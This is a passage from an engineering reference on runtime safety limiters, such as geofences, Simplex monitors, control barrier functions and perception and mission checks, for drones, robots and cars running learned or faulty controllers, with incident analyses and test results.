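On 8 January 2025 a DJI drone of this class hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, damaged its wing and put it out of service for a time. The collision happened five days before the withdrawal of the old fence, so the withdrawal did not cause it. It is also unclear whether the fence failed. Moore writes that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed outside the temporary flight restrictions, so there may have been no zone to enforce. FBI officials cited by Popular Science thought the drone had violated the restrictions. If they were right, the fence may have malfunctioned, or the pilot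 may have unlocked the zone or flown with an old map.

Reported sightings are a poor measure of what changed when DJI withdrew its geofence. According to Young and colleagues, the FAA was already receiving more than 100 reports of improper drone flights a month while the fence was in force. In late 2024, American agencies received more than 5,000 reports within weeks, and Popular Science notes that many of these may have been sightings of airliners, satellites or planets. Counting the flights DJI logged inside the former zones before and after the change would be much more informative.

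The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to build in geofences. DJI could therefore remove this safeguard from most of the small drones in the country through a software update, without anyone's permission.

### NASA's Safeguard

NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard to keep a drone inside its limits even if the autopilot fails. It is a Simplex design for uncertified autopilots. It runs both ray casting and the winding-number method on every position update. One output line sends a warning to the autopilot, or to other software that can steer the drone away, and the other sends a terminate signal to a separate mechanism, such as a parachute or a switch that cuts motor power.

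Young and colleagues define three boundaries for each zone:

- The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross.
- The terminate boundary is set back from it by ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel after termination.
- The warning boundary is set back farther, by ε multiplied by a factor ρ, which is greater than 1 and which the operator chooses.

ε depends on speed, so the buffers grow and shrink during the flight. With the assumptions in the table, a drone flying at 8 m/s and 30 m up has an ε of 24 m. If the autopilot takes half a second to react to a warning, the drone covers another 4 m before it brakes, so the warning has to come at least 28 m from the line. That makes ρ about 1.2. Once the drone brakes at 3 m/s², ε shrinks by about 9 m every second, so the terminate boundary recedes faster than the drone approaches it. A drone that obeys the warning therefore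 does not trigger a termination by accident.

The team used a mathematical proof tool to prove the boundary-detection algorithms correct, which also exposed problematic shapes that ordinary testing might have missed. They developed the software to NASA's standard for mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft and applied aviation standards to the coordinates, because even a proven algorithm will enforce the wrong fence if someone enters a corner's coordinates incorrectly.

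Young and colleagues describe two flight tests of Safeguard. In the first, the device was not connected to anything, and an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the same boundary. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In the second, the drone flew along a street at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone above a junction. When it reached the warning line, it stopped and backed away. The autopilot then resumed its flight plan, and the drone approached the zone and turned back twice more. Safeguard kept the drone out of the zone, but the autopilot had no instruction to choose another route. A learned controller with a fixed goal could repeat this until the battery ran out.

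The researchers then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone stayed out of the zone. They used landings in many of the tests to avoid wrecking their aircraft. The result is less convincing because a landing needs a working flight controller, and there might not be one in a real autopilot failure.

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which Safeguard did cut the power to drones' motors. NASA was preparing a drone competition and connected Safeguard to an electronic wire cutter. At first the terminate signal only switched on a light. Then the cutter severed a spare wire, and finally the wire that supplied the motors. The team deliberately brought down two drones of different types this way.

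The competition area was a square 50 m wide, and the nearest part of the fence was about 27 m from its edge. The team chose a maximum speed of 5 m/s and a maximum height of 30 m, and planned for winds of up to 15 knots (7.7 m/s). A fall from 30 m takes about 2.5 s. Even if a drone drifted at full wind speed throughout the fall, it would land about 19 m away, which leaves 8 m for reaction time and for the propellers to stop spinning.

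The team moved the satellite antenna from a lower tray to the top of the drone, where it had a clear view of the sky. This reduced the errors in position and height by "approximately 500% and 200%", according to the report. An error cannot shrink by more than 100 per cent, so this presumably means that the errors were several times larger before the move.

The campaign consisted of 48 flights totalling four hours in the air. Even four hours without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that failures happen less often than about 0.75 times an hour. The two terminations are even weaker evidence, because a device that failed three times out of four would have about a 6% chance of working twice in a row. The case for Safeguard therefore depends mainly on its proofs and simplicity.

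Weight also limits which drones can carry it. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged version would weigh about 8 ounces (230 g), nearly as much as a drone of the kind that hit the firefighting aircraft. NASA has continued the work with larger aircraft and broader functions. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which a system outside the autopilot estimated risk in flight and could carry out an emergency manoeuvre, automatically or through the pilot.

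### What the enforcer's proof leaves open

De Niza and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute built a limiter and proved that it keeps the drone inside a rectangle. In their laboratory test, six motion-capture cameras located the drone by reflective dots on its back, and the limiter ran on a laptop. The test therefore supports the logic of the fence but does not show that the fence would work outdoors, where drones get their position from satellites.

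The buffer has to include position error. If the receiver may be wrong by 5 m, the limiter has to act 5 m earlier on every side. In a square 50 m wide, this reduces the usable area from 2,500 to 1,600 m², before any allowance for stopping.

For each side of the rectangle, the limiter has a 150-degree range of directions that lead away from that side. Near a corner, a direction that leads away from one side may point almost straight at the other. The definition of a safe command excludes such a direction, so the program has to choose one that leads away from both sides.

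The paper also lets the designer decide what to do with a late command. When the learned controller is late, the timer makes the drone hover, but the command still arrives eventually. For a fence, discarding it is probably safer, because the controller calculated it for a position the drone may have left.

### The containment rule in SORA

European regulators do not usually prescribe a particular geofence. For flights that are too risky for the standard rules but don't need a fully certified aircraft, they use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) sorts operations into six Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAIL), with stricter requirements at higher levels. Under the earlier version 2.0, the assumed rate of losing control falls tenfold with each level, from 10⁻¹ per flight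 hour at SAIL I to 10⁻⁶ at SAIL VI, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency.

Containment concerns what happens after that. The drone is meant to stay in its operational volume. A ground risk buffer, where it may crash, surrounds this volume, and the adjacent area, where it must not go, lies beyond the buffer. In the British version of the rules, the UK CAA's *COR*, an operator can meet the lowest level of containment by showing either that no probable single failure takes the drone out of its operational volume or that the drone leaves the volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours.

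Together, this limit and Traficom's figures show how often the fence must keep a drone inside the volume after a loss of control. A SAIL II operation loses control up to once in 100 hours, so no more than one loss in ten may take the drone outside. At SAIL I, no more than one loss in a hundred may do so. At SAIL III, an operation would stay within the limit even if nearly every loss of control ended outside the volume.

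European rules, quoted in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511* (2021), are stricter where the neighbouring area is much more dangerous to fly over, for instance because it is crowded. No single failure of the drone, or of any outside system it depends on, may take it beyond the ground risk buffer. Developers must also follow an accepted standard for any software whose errors could directly take the drone beyond that buffer. If an independent device can reliably end the flight, a learned controller's errors can no longer directly do this, so the standard applies to the device instead.

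CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation* extends the adjacent area as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. A runaway drone can go much farther. In May 2020, operators in Latvia lost control of a 25 kg experimental drone that, according to the AAIB, could fly at about 70 km/h and had fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga airport, and searchers found the drone in a tree 13 days later.

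Operators dispute the probabilities behind the rule. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) explains that SORA 2.5 assumes a drone leaves its operational volume once in 1,000 hours and that a flight termination system then fails one time in ten. Together, these give one flyaway in 10,000 hours. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), by DCRO, the Dutch trade association for professional operators, puts departures from the volume at about one in 100,000 hours. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports the association's figure for flyaways as about one in a million hours.

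ARPAS-UK has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its *DCRO White Paper on The Probability of a UAS Flyaway* covers 1.4 million flight hours from 2011 to 2023, with a single confirmed flyaway. If that count is complete, the true rate is below about 3.4 per million hours with 95% confidence, roughly thirty times lower than SORA assumes. It is hard to know whether the count is complete because the operators supplied their own records. They were also trained professionals with well-maintained drones, and the white paper does not extend its findings to hobbyists. Some of the difference is deliberate, since EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA's assumptions as meant to be both conservative and credible.

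The dispute affects whether a termination device is worth having. If the Dutch figure is right, a drone leaves its volume once in 100,000 hours. A device that needlessly cuts the power once in 10,000 hours would then cause at least ten crashes for every departure it prevented. That may be acceptable over a cleared field, but it would not be over a street.

Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the drone and its termination device fail independently. If one in ten departures had a cause that also disabled the device, the flyaway rate would rise from 1 to 1.9 per 10,000 hours.

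### The Alauda accident

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda demonstrated a remote-controlled racing prototype, the Airspeeder Mk II, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The aircraft was 3 m long, weighed 95 kg and had four rotors. It had no satellite receiver, so it could not be geofenced. Instead, a human pilot had to follow written rules that set a marked display area, a maximum height of 20 m and a maximum speed of 11 m/s. If the pilot lost control, a colleague was to cut the power with a radio-operated kill switch.

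The British regulator had checked the distances. If the power failed at the maximum height and speed, the aircraft would hit the ground after 2.02 s and 22 m. A 45 m safety zone and another 30 m of ground separated the display area from the guests. The AAIB calculated that the crew would have to operate the switch within 2.1 s for the aircraft to land inside the safety zone, and would have 4.8 s before it could reach the viewing platform. In that time, the pilot had to notice the problem and tell his colleague, who then had to enter a command on a laptop.

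These calculations depended on a speed limit, but the aircraft had no speed limiter and the pilot had no speed display. From video recordings, the investigators worked out an average speed of 12.9 m/s and a maximum of 25 m/s. At 25 m/s, the aircraft would hit the ground 50 m from where it lost power, outside the safety zone even if the crew reacted instantly. The crew would have had about one second to keep it off the viewing platform. The aircraft also flew partly inside the safety zone. The map was out of date because the aerodrome had since moved the runway edge, which served as a reference line, by 15 m.

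About 65 seconds after take-off the aircraft levelled off without a command from the pilot, because it had lost its radio link. Alauda had designed it to respond this way and to hold the last throttle setting, which was high enough to make it climb. The colleague tried the kill switch, but it didn't work. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes, to about 8,000 feet (2,400 m), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then the battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field, 40 m from occupied houses and 700 m outside its permitted area. It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. In the lowest-risk category of drone flights, European rules forbid intentionally flying a drone over uninvolved people if it can deliver more than 80 joules on impact.

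Nobody was hurt. The investigators thought that either radio interference or a fault on board had broken the link. The transmitter was set to a hundredth of the power Alauda had used in Australia and operated on a frequency that British rules did not permit for aircraft.

The investigators could not establish why the kill switch failed. In the wreckage, a relay and a battery lead had come off its circuit board, and the loss of either would have disabled it. But the impact may have torn them off, and the switch worked every time once they were reattached. The circuit was built on a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and it failed every class of the relevant assembly standard. The crew had tested the switch on the ground before take-off but had never surveyed its radio reception across the display area.

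The switch had its own battery and radio frequency, but its receiver sat in the same box as the flight controller. The company had taken that box from a second aircraft after a hard landing the day before and had not inspected it in detail. Vibration or damage from that landing could have affected both the receiver and the flight controller. This has not been established, but it shows how separate circuits can fail from the same cause.

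Two design decisions made a failed kill switch dangerous. First, Alauda wired the relay so that the flight controller kept its power if the switch failed, because the company wanted to avoid losing an aircraft to a faulty switch. With the opposite wiring, a failed switch would have cut the power and brought the aircraft down, which the AAIB considered more acceptable over a cleared area. Second, the radio link to the switch worked in only one direction, so the crew could not tell during the flight whether the switch still worked. Both problems would be solved if the ground station sent a signal every second and the aircraft cut its power when the signal stopped. But every short radio dropout would then cause a crash unless the designers allowed a brief delay.

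The AAIB concluded that the kill switch should have triggered automatically as soon as the control link failed. That would have removed the delay while a person reacted, although it would not have helped if the relay had already come loose. The regulator did not inspect the aircraft before issuing its permission. Alauda claimed "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy" in its safety documents, one of which listed a return-to-home function that the aircraft did not have.

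### When the satellite position is wrong

An independent geofence still fails if it has the wrong position for the drone. Buildings can block satellite signals or reflect them so that they arrive late and shift the calculated position. Jamming drowns out the weak signals with radio noise. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver calculates a plausible but wrong position.

A lost position is the easier case because the software can detect it, but the drone still cannot hold a hover against the wind without one. AAIB describes a DJI Matrice 600 that reported a "GPS Compass" error and reverted to manual flight. The pilot ordered it to return home. By the time he realised it was not responding, it was out of sight, and it drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house.

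Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can bridge a short gap. Their position error grows with the square of the time:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² makes a drone's position estimate wrong by 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 22.5 m after 30. With a margin of 27 m, like the one in NASA's competition area, the geofence would have to trigger a landing within about half a minute.

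A false position is worse because the fence keeps working normally with the wrong coordinates, so the drone can leave its area without setting off an alarm. A false position outside the fence can also trigger a flight termination while the drone is where it should be. If the autopilot and the fence both use satellite positioning, one false signal gives both the wrong position, even if they run on separate computers.

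The main defence is a second position source that does not use satellites. For Safeguard, Young and colleagues chose Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, and flew many tests close to buildings to degrade the satellite signals. Ground transmitters suit a fixed site such as a port or a factory, but nobody will install them along every delivery route. If the two sources disagree, the device cannot determine which is wrong, so it has to treat the position as lost. A third source would allow a majority vote.

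Inertial sensors help here too, because they reveal a jump in position too sudden for the drone to have made. They are much less useful against a false position that drifts away slowly, since the drift looks like the sensors' own error. Simpler precautions are an antenna with a clear view of the sky and a wider buffer near tall buildings. Under the stricter European containment rule, a fence that relies on satellites alone cannot be the only thing keeping the drone out of the adjacent area, because losing that one outside system could let the drone escape.

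## Tests of learned controllers behind a limiter

Human pilots or conventional autopilots flew most of the drones in the geofence tests. In a smaller set of experiments, researchers put a learned or deliberately broken controller behind a limiter and counted the failures that still occurred. Most of the large counts come from simulation, where a crash does no damage.

Two of the experiments, from 2018 and 2021, are dated. Their learned components were small, and some robots now run on far larger models. The results are still relevant to limiters because the switching logic has changed little since.

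### History: SOTER's drones

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots that builds on the Simplex architecture. The programmer supplies an untrusted controller, a safe controller and a definition of the safe region, and the framework's compiler generates the monitor that switches between the two controllers. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues tested it on a drone that patrols a simulated city.

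At fixed intervals, the monitor calculates every position the drone could reach within the next two intervals, whatever the untrusted controller commands. If any of those positions is inside a building, the safe controller takes over until the drone is well clear. The interval is 150 milliseconds in the published code example, so at 4 m/s, roughly the average speed in the tests, the monitor has to check about 1.2 m ahead.

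A longer interval would push the switching boundary farther from the buildings and leave more of the city to the safe controller, which is slower. On one course, the drone took 24 seconds with only the safe controller, 14 seconds with both controllers, and 10 seconds with only the untrusted one, which could hit obstacles.

SOTER also guarded the battery and the route. The battery monitor calculated how much charge would remain if the controller used as much as possible before the monitor could react. If that would not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the monitor triggered a landing. The route monitor checked whether planned routes led through obstacles. Some did, because the researchers had put bugs into the route planner.

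The main test was 104 hours of simulated flight over about 1,505 km. The untrusted controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time, and the safe ones took over 109 times to avert a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had commanded a switch to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it in time for the drone to recover.

If the crashes come on top of the 109 successful interventions, as the wording suggests, the limiter failed in about a quarter of the cases in which the drone needed it. That is one crash every three hours, or more than 3,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures in the lowest performance level. (The comparison is loose, because performance levels count random hardware failures and this was a problem of software timing.)

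SOTER comes with a proof that a correctly built module keeps the drone in its safe region. The proof assumes that each program runs when it should, which the ordinary operating system in the tests did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which does guarantee this, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for later work. The test conditions were also easy, with stationary obstacles, a complete map of them, no wind, and position data that the researchers assumed was reliable. They also flew a real drone, but the counts come from the simulator.

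### History: a fallback nobody has verified

A Simplex system needs a fallback controller that engineers can verify, and for a complicated machine they may not be able to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proposed a way to do without it. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.) Their limiter checks a complete escape plan before every step:

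1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely.
3. The limiter simulates the whole series. If every state along the way is safe, it stores the series and carries out the first command.
4. If the simulation shows a problem or takes too long, the limiter discards the new series and continues with the one it stored before.

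The machine starts with a safe plan, and the limiter replaces a plan only with another safe plan. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce nonsense.

In one simulation, 12 robots on a circle each had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used conventional optimisation, which the researchers could make unsafe by stopping the calculation early. The limiter rejected ten proposals, and the robots never came closer together than 1.724 units, just over the required minimum of 1.7.

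The other simulation used a detailed model of F-16 fighters. The main controller flew every aircraft straight across a circle, so that they would all meet in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress the large lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu gives turn instructions for one aircraft and one intruder, and the researchers extended it to larger groups. The limiter had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

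| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were already safe without the limiter. Adding it let the aircraft pass much closer together, which is an advantage because the networks had steered them on unnecessarily wide detours.

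The half-foot margin in the last row depends on a simulation that matches the aircraft exactly. In real flight, position errors and the effect of wind would be many times larger than that. Mehmood and colleagues show how to account for such uncertainty, but only for the robots, whose motion is much simpler.

Computing time is another obstacle. In the study, a laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. The aircraft need almost a minute to reach the middle of the largest circle, and checking a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system makes a new decision every two seconds. Parallel computing would help, and a late check is not dangerous, because the aircraft continue with the stored plan. But the first stored plan is to fly in circles forever, so if every check were late, no aircraft would get across.

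A stored plan would not necessarily have saved SOTER's drones either. The program that sends the stored commands also has to run on time.

### A pendulum with 24 microseconds to spare

Nesti and colleagues, who built the rover in Pisa, addressed the timing problem in 2025 on their balancing pole. A neural network with 128 hidden neurons kept the pole upright, sending a command every 4 milliseconds from a computer partition running Linux. The safety monitor ran every 2 milliseconds in a separate partition running a real-time operating system. It checked the angles and speeds of the pole and its arm, and whether a new command had arrived, so it treated late commands as faults, as well as bad ones.

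In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, only 24 microseconds under the deadline, which is a very thin margin for such a small network. If the network missed the deadline, the monitor could still switch control of the pole to the safe controller, because neither the monitor nor the safe controller depends on Linux.

The fault in this experiment was a hard push. The network's response drove the pole towards instability, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the pole back. Nesti and colleagues show a sample of this behaviour but do not report how many trials they ran.

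They also skipped a step that Sha's rule requires, predicting the state that the next command will lead to. Their monitor checked only the current state, to save computing time. They argue that their calculated boundary was cautious and that skipping the prediction never caused a problem in their experiments. Both points are reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, because nobody is hurt if it falls.

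### A path-following robot with reversed steering

A test on a prototype robot from Freiberg and Lisbon, built to deliver parcels in cities, shows how much this prediction can matter. The robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a conventional controller a simple fault by reversing its turning commands, so that it steered away from the path when it should have steered towards it.

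The fallback controller steers towards a point on the path a little way ahead. It has a slower version that can recover from more situations and a faster version that usually gets back to the path sooner. For each version, the researchers calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it was certain to recover without crossing the 1 m line. While the robot drives, the limiter predicts where the next command will take it and switches to the fallback if neither version could recover from there.

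They first ran 4,000 simulations with the same simplified equations as in the calculation. Each run included three seconds of reversed steering. The limiter predicted only one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. This agreed with the theory, under which one step is enough.

It was not enough in a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, where the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m. The result was worse on the real robot. The table combines the tests on circular tracks of three curvatures, using each version of the fallback alone and both together.

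| Prediction | Interventions | Interventions that broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

In the equations, the robot turns the moment it receives a command. A real robot needs time to stop turning one way and start turning the other, and its wheels slip while it does so. A fallback that takes over at the last moment the equations allow is therefore too late.

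All three violations at half a second occurred when both versions of the fallback were available and the limiter switched to the faster one. Used alone, each version handled 86 interventions at this setting without a violation. The second version was included to shorten recovery, but the extra handover it allowed caused the violations.

None of the 70 interventions failed with 0.75 seconds of prediction, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 4.3 per cent. The 0.75-second setting also came from trial and error rather than the proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the equations, so that the margin would follow from the proof.

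Only the last test involved a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. The researchers set the prediction horizon to 0.6 seconds and let the network drive an urban test track three times. Excluding the start and end of the track, the limiter intervened three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three drives with a network that already drove well.

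SOTER's timing problem did not recur. The limiter had 50 milliseconds for each decision. Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, it took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. The researchers still want to find out why the slowest decision took so much longer than the average.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter corrects the learned controller's commands instead of switching to another controller, and the usual mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function. This is a quantity h that engineers calculate from the state of the machine. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter enforces one rule:

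rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. In other words, h may not fall faster than α times its current value. The closer the machine gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary itself h may not fall at all.

For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance d to the wall. The rule then limits the robot's approach speed to α × d. If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is 2 m away, 1 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 10 cm. If it always drives as fast as the rule allows, its distance to the wall halves about every 0.7 seconds, so the robot never reaches the wall.

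Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall and the learned controller commands 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.8 m/s sideways. The smallest change that satisfies the rule is to cut the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leave the sideways speed unchanged. If the controller commands only 0.6 m/s towards the wall, the filter changes nothing.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 0.3 m too high. The filter applies the same rule to this reading and allows a speed of α × (d + 0.3). When the robot reaches the boundary, the sensor still reads 0.3 m, so the filter lets the robot continue at 0.3 m/s. If the boundary is a line on the floor, the robot crosses it, slows down smoothly and settles 0.3 m past it. If the boundary is a wall, the robot hits it at 0.3 m/s and keeps pushing. The filter's data show no violation in either case, because the robot's speed stayed within the limit calculated from the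 wrong distance.

The fix is to define h as the measured distance minus the largest possible error. With 0.3 m subtracted, the robot stops short of the wall or, at worst, right at it. However, someone has to know the largest possible error, which can't be derived from the proof.

The rule also depends on a model of how the robot moves, and it works only if the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. If α is 2 per second, the rule allows a speed of 2 m/s at 1 m from the wall. The warehouse robot in the stopping-distance example at the start of this reference needs 1.4 m to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall. With braking of 2 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s, α can be at most 1 per second, with a further margin for reaction time. The path-following robot had the same problem because its limiter used equations for a more agile machine than the real one.

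Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex over a safety filter for practical reasons. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the filter's correction on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. For many machines, the smallest correction is also difficult to calculate and may not be found in time. Sometimes no permissible command exists, for instance when a robot between a wall and an approaching cart cannot back away from one without getting too close to the other. Finding a valid h remains an open problem for complicated machines with limited motor power.

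### Limiters for perception

A safety margin can compensate for a sensor that is 0.3 m off, but not for one that misses an object completely. Some limiters therefore monitor perception instead of motion, to catch objects that a car's learned vision system fails to detect.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Beside the neural network that drives the car, a conventional program groups the points from a laser scanner into objects. It does not classify them and only determines whether something is there. Its geometry is simple enough to prove which objects it is certain to detect, namely those that satisfy

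height of object ≥ k × distance + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. If the network has missed such an object, the limiter brakes.

The guarantee implies a speed limit, which depends on how small an object the car must never hit. Somebody has to choose that size. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The program is then certain to detect an object 0.5 m high from 30 m away, but one 0.3 m high from only 10 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car can stop within 30 m from a speed of up to 58 km/h, but within 10 m only from up to 30 km/h.

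Perception Simplex treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, so it brakes for vehicles parked beside the road. Bansal and colleagues want to avoid this by giving the limiter the positions of the lanes. It would then brake for an object in the car's own lane, come off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignore the rest. But the lane positions come from the neural network, and safety standards do not allow a limiter to depend on information that nobody can verify.

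Their answer is to sort the network's outputs by how errors spread:

- The limiter may not use anything that the network's obstacle detection itself relies on. An error there could cause both the network and the limiter to miss the same object.
- It may use outputs that neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it, and they place lane detection in this group.

The paper proves that, under this rule, the car remains as safe as before when only obstacle detection fails. It also argues that a self-driving car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, so making the limiter rely on lane detection adds little risk.

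That argument is weaker than the proof. In the test system, one network produces both the obstacles and the lanes from the same camera and laser data. The two outputs count as independent under the definition because neither feeds into the other, but an unfamiliar scene could make both wrong at once. The original limiter would then still brake for the missed object, while the new one might place the object in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

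Bansal and colleagues' formula can be used to compare the limiters when lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. Suppose the lane error alone leads to a dangerous command 20 per cent of the time, the missed obstacle does so 50 per cent of the time, and the lane error misleads the limiter half the time. The chance of a dangerous command is then 60 per cent without a limiter, 20 per cent with the original one and 40 per cent with the new one. The inputs are invented for illustration, but the three cases always rank in this order. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the added risk and accept it in return for less unnecessary braking.

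The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It therefore suits a motorway with separated carriageways much better than a street where a child might run out. The main tests took place in a driving simulator, in clear daylight without traffic, with a parked obstacle that the researchers had hidden from the network.

### Limiters for whole missions

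A car can drive safely and still go to the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They corrupted the high-level commands so that the car skipped a checkpoint, headed into a restricted area or wasted fuel on delays. They tested each method on 108 such runs.

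| Method | Missions completed | Runs with the fault detected | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex limiter for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Check of the mission's current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Limiter that predicts the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The driving-safety limiter checks for collisions and the edge of the road. It detected none of the injected faults, because none of them directly violates those limits. Checking the current state detected many of the faults but did not lead to more completed missions, because by then it was often too late to recover. The limiter that worked best simulated each command several steps ahead and rejected it if the mission could no longer succeed. With predictions of only one or two steps, little more than half of the missions succeeded.

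Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs in which this limiter still failed. It had activated the fallback controller in all of them. The fallback only slows the car and follows the lane, so it does not return the car to a missed checkpoint. They conclude that recovery is now a bigger weakness than detection. That seems right, although detection was late or absent in nine runs. More worryingly, 24 of the 30 were failures of ordinary driving safety, and only six were entries into a restricted area. Traffic was dense in 21 runs, and slowing down is evidently not always safe in dense traffic.

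They also tried a learned controller, a network that other developers had trained for motorway driving. In 36 runs per method, it completed 28 per cent of the missions without a limiter, 25 per cent with the limiter for driving safety and 75 per cent with the mission limiter.

Nuisance interventions are harder to judge, because the published percentages suggest only about six fault-free runs for each setting. With a four-step prediction, the limiter rejected 8 per cent of the acceptable commands in those runs. The whole study was simulated, and the main planner followed fixed rules.

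### Robots that follow instructions

The mission limiter works because someone has written the mission as a list of checkpoints and forbidden areas. Such a list is much harder to write for robots driven by vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements of a robot arm.

Engineers can put a safety filter between such a model and the motors, because the filter needs only the commands and the positions of the arm and the objects around it. Tests of the filter should measure both the share of tasks the robot completes and the share of attempts that end in a collision, because a filter that never let the arm move would prevent every collision but also keep the robot from completing any task.

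The filter must also allow the robot to touch things. If it keeps the arm 5 cm away from every object, the robot can never pick up the cup, so something has to switch off the barrier around the cup and leave the others in place. The choice of object depends on how the model interprets the instruction. If the model misidentifies a glass vase as the cup, the filter lets the arm grasp the vase. Designers can at least make the barriers around people permanent, except when the robot has to hand something over, which requires the force limits for contact.

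### Harms outside speed, force and place

A robot can bring a hospital patient the wrong tablets while staying within every limit on speed, force and place. Stricter limits would not correct the mistake, though a slower robot might give a nurse more time to notice it.

People can also manipulate such robots into harmful acts.

A limiter can prevent a harmful act only if it measures something that differs between that act and a harmless one. In each case below, the robot's movements could be identical in the harmful and harmless acts.

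| Harmful act | What a check would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Giving a patient the wrong medicine | What the medicine is and who should get it |
| Opening the front door to a stranger | Who is outside and whether they may come in |
| Throwing away a document somebody needs | What the paper is and whether anybody wants to keep it |
| Walking past a person who has collapsed | That the person needs help |

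The medicine is the easiest of these, because hospitals already label both medicines and patients. A scanner in the gripper could read the codes on the packet and the patient's wristband, and a small conventional program could keep the gripper closed unless both match the prescription. Such a program is as easy to verify as a speed limit and does not depend on the model, but it would not catch a packet filled with the wrong tablets, because it checks only the label.

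The document is a harder case because it has no label for the limiter to read. The limiter would need a learned model to recognise it, so again nobody could verify the limiter. A simpler precaution is to make the action reversible, for example by having the robot put papers in a box that a person empties once a week.

The last case is different because the harm comes from something the robot fails to do. A limiter that only blocks or reduces commands can't make the robot fetch help. Getting help would take a separate alarm, such as a fall detector that calls a nurse whether or not the robot reacts.

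Each of these checks covers one act that someone anticipated. That can be enough for a robot with a few fixed tasks. A general-purpose robot can do far more than anyone can list, so restricting what it has access to may work better. For example, a robot without a key to the medicine cabinet cannot hand out the wrong tablets from it, whatever the model commands.

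## Automatic ground avoidance and AI pilots in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot and pulls up if the jet is about to hit the ground. It has flown on American F-16 fighters since September 2014, and the Air Force publishes a count of the lives it has saved. This record is much longer than a few dozen test runs, which can't show how well a limiter prevents rare accidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system over three decades, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

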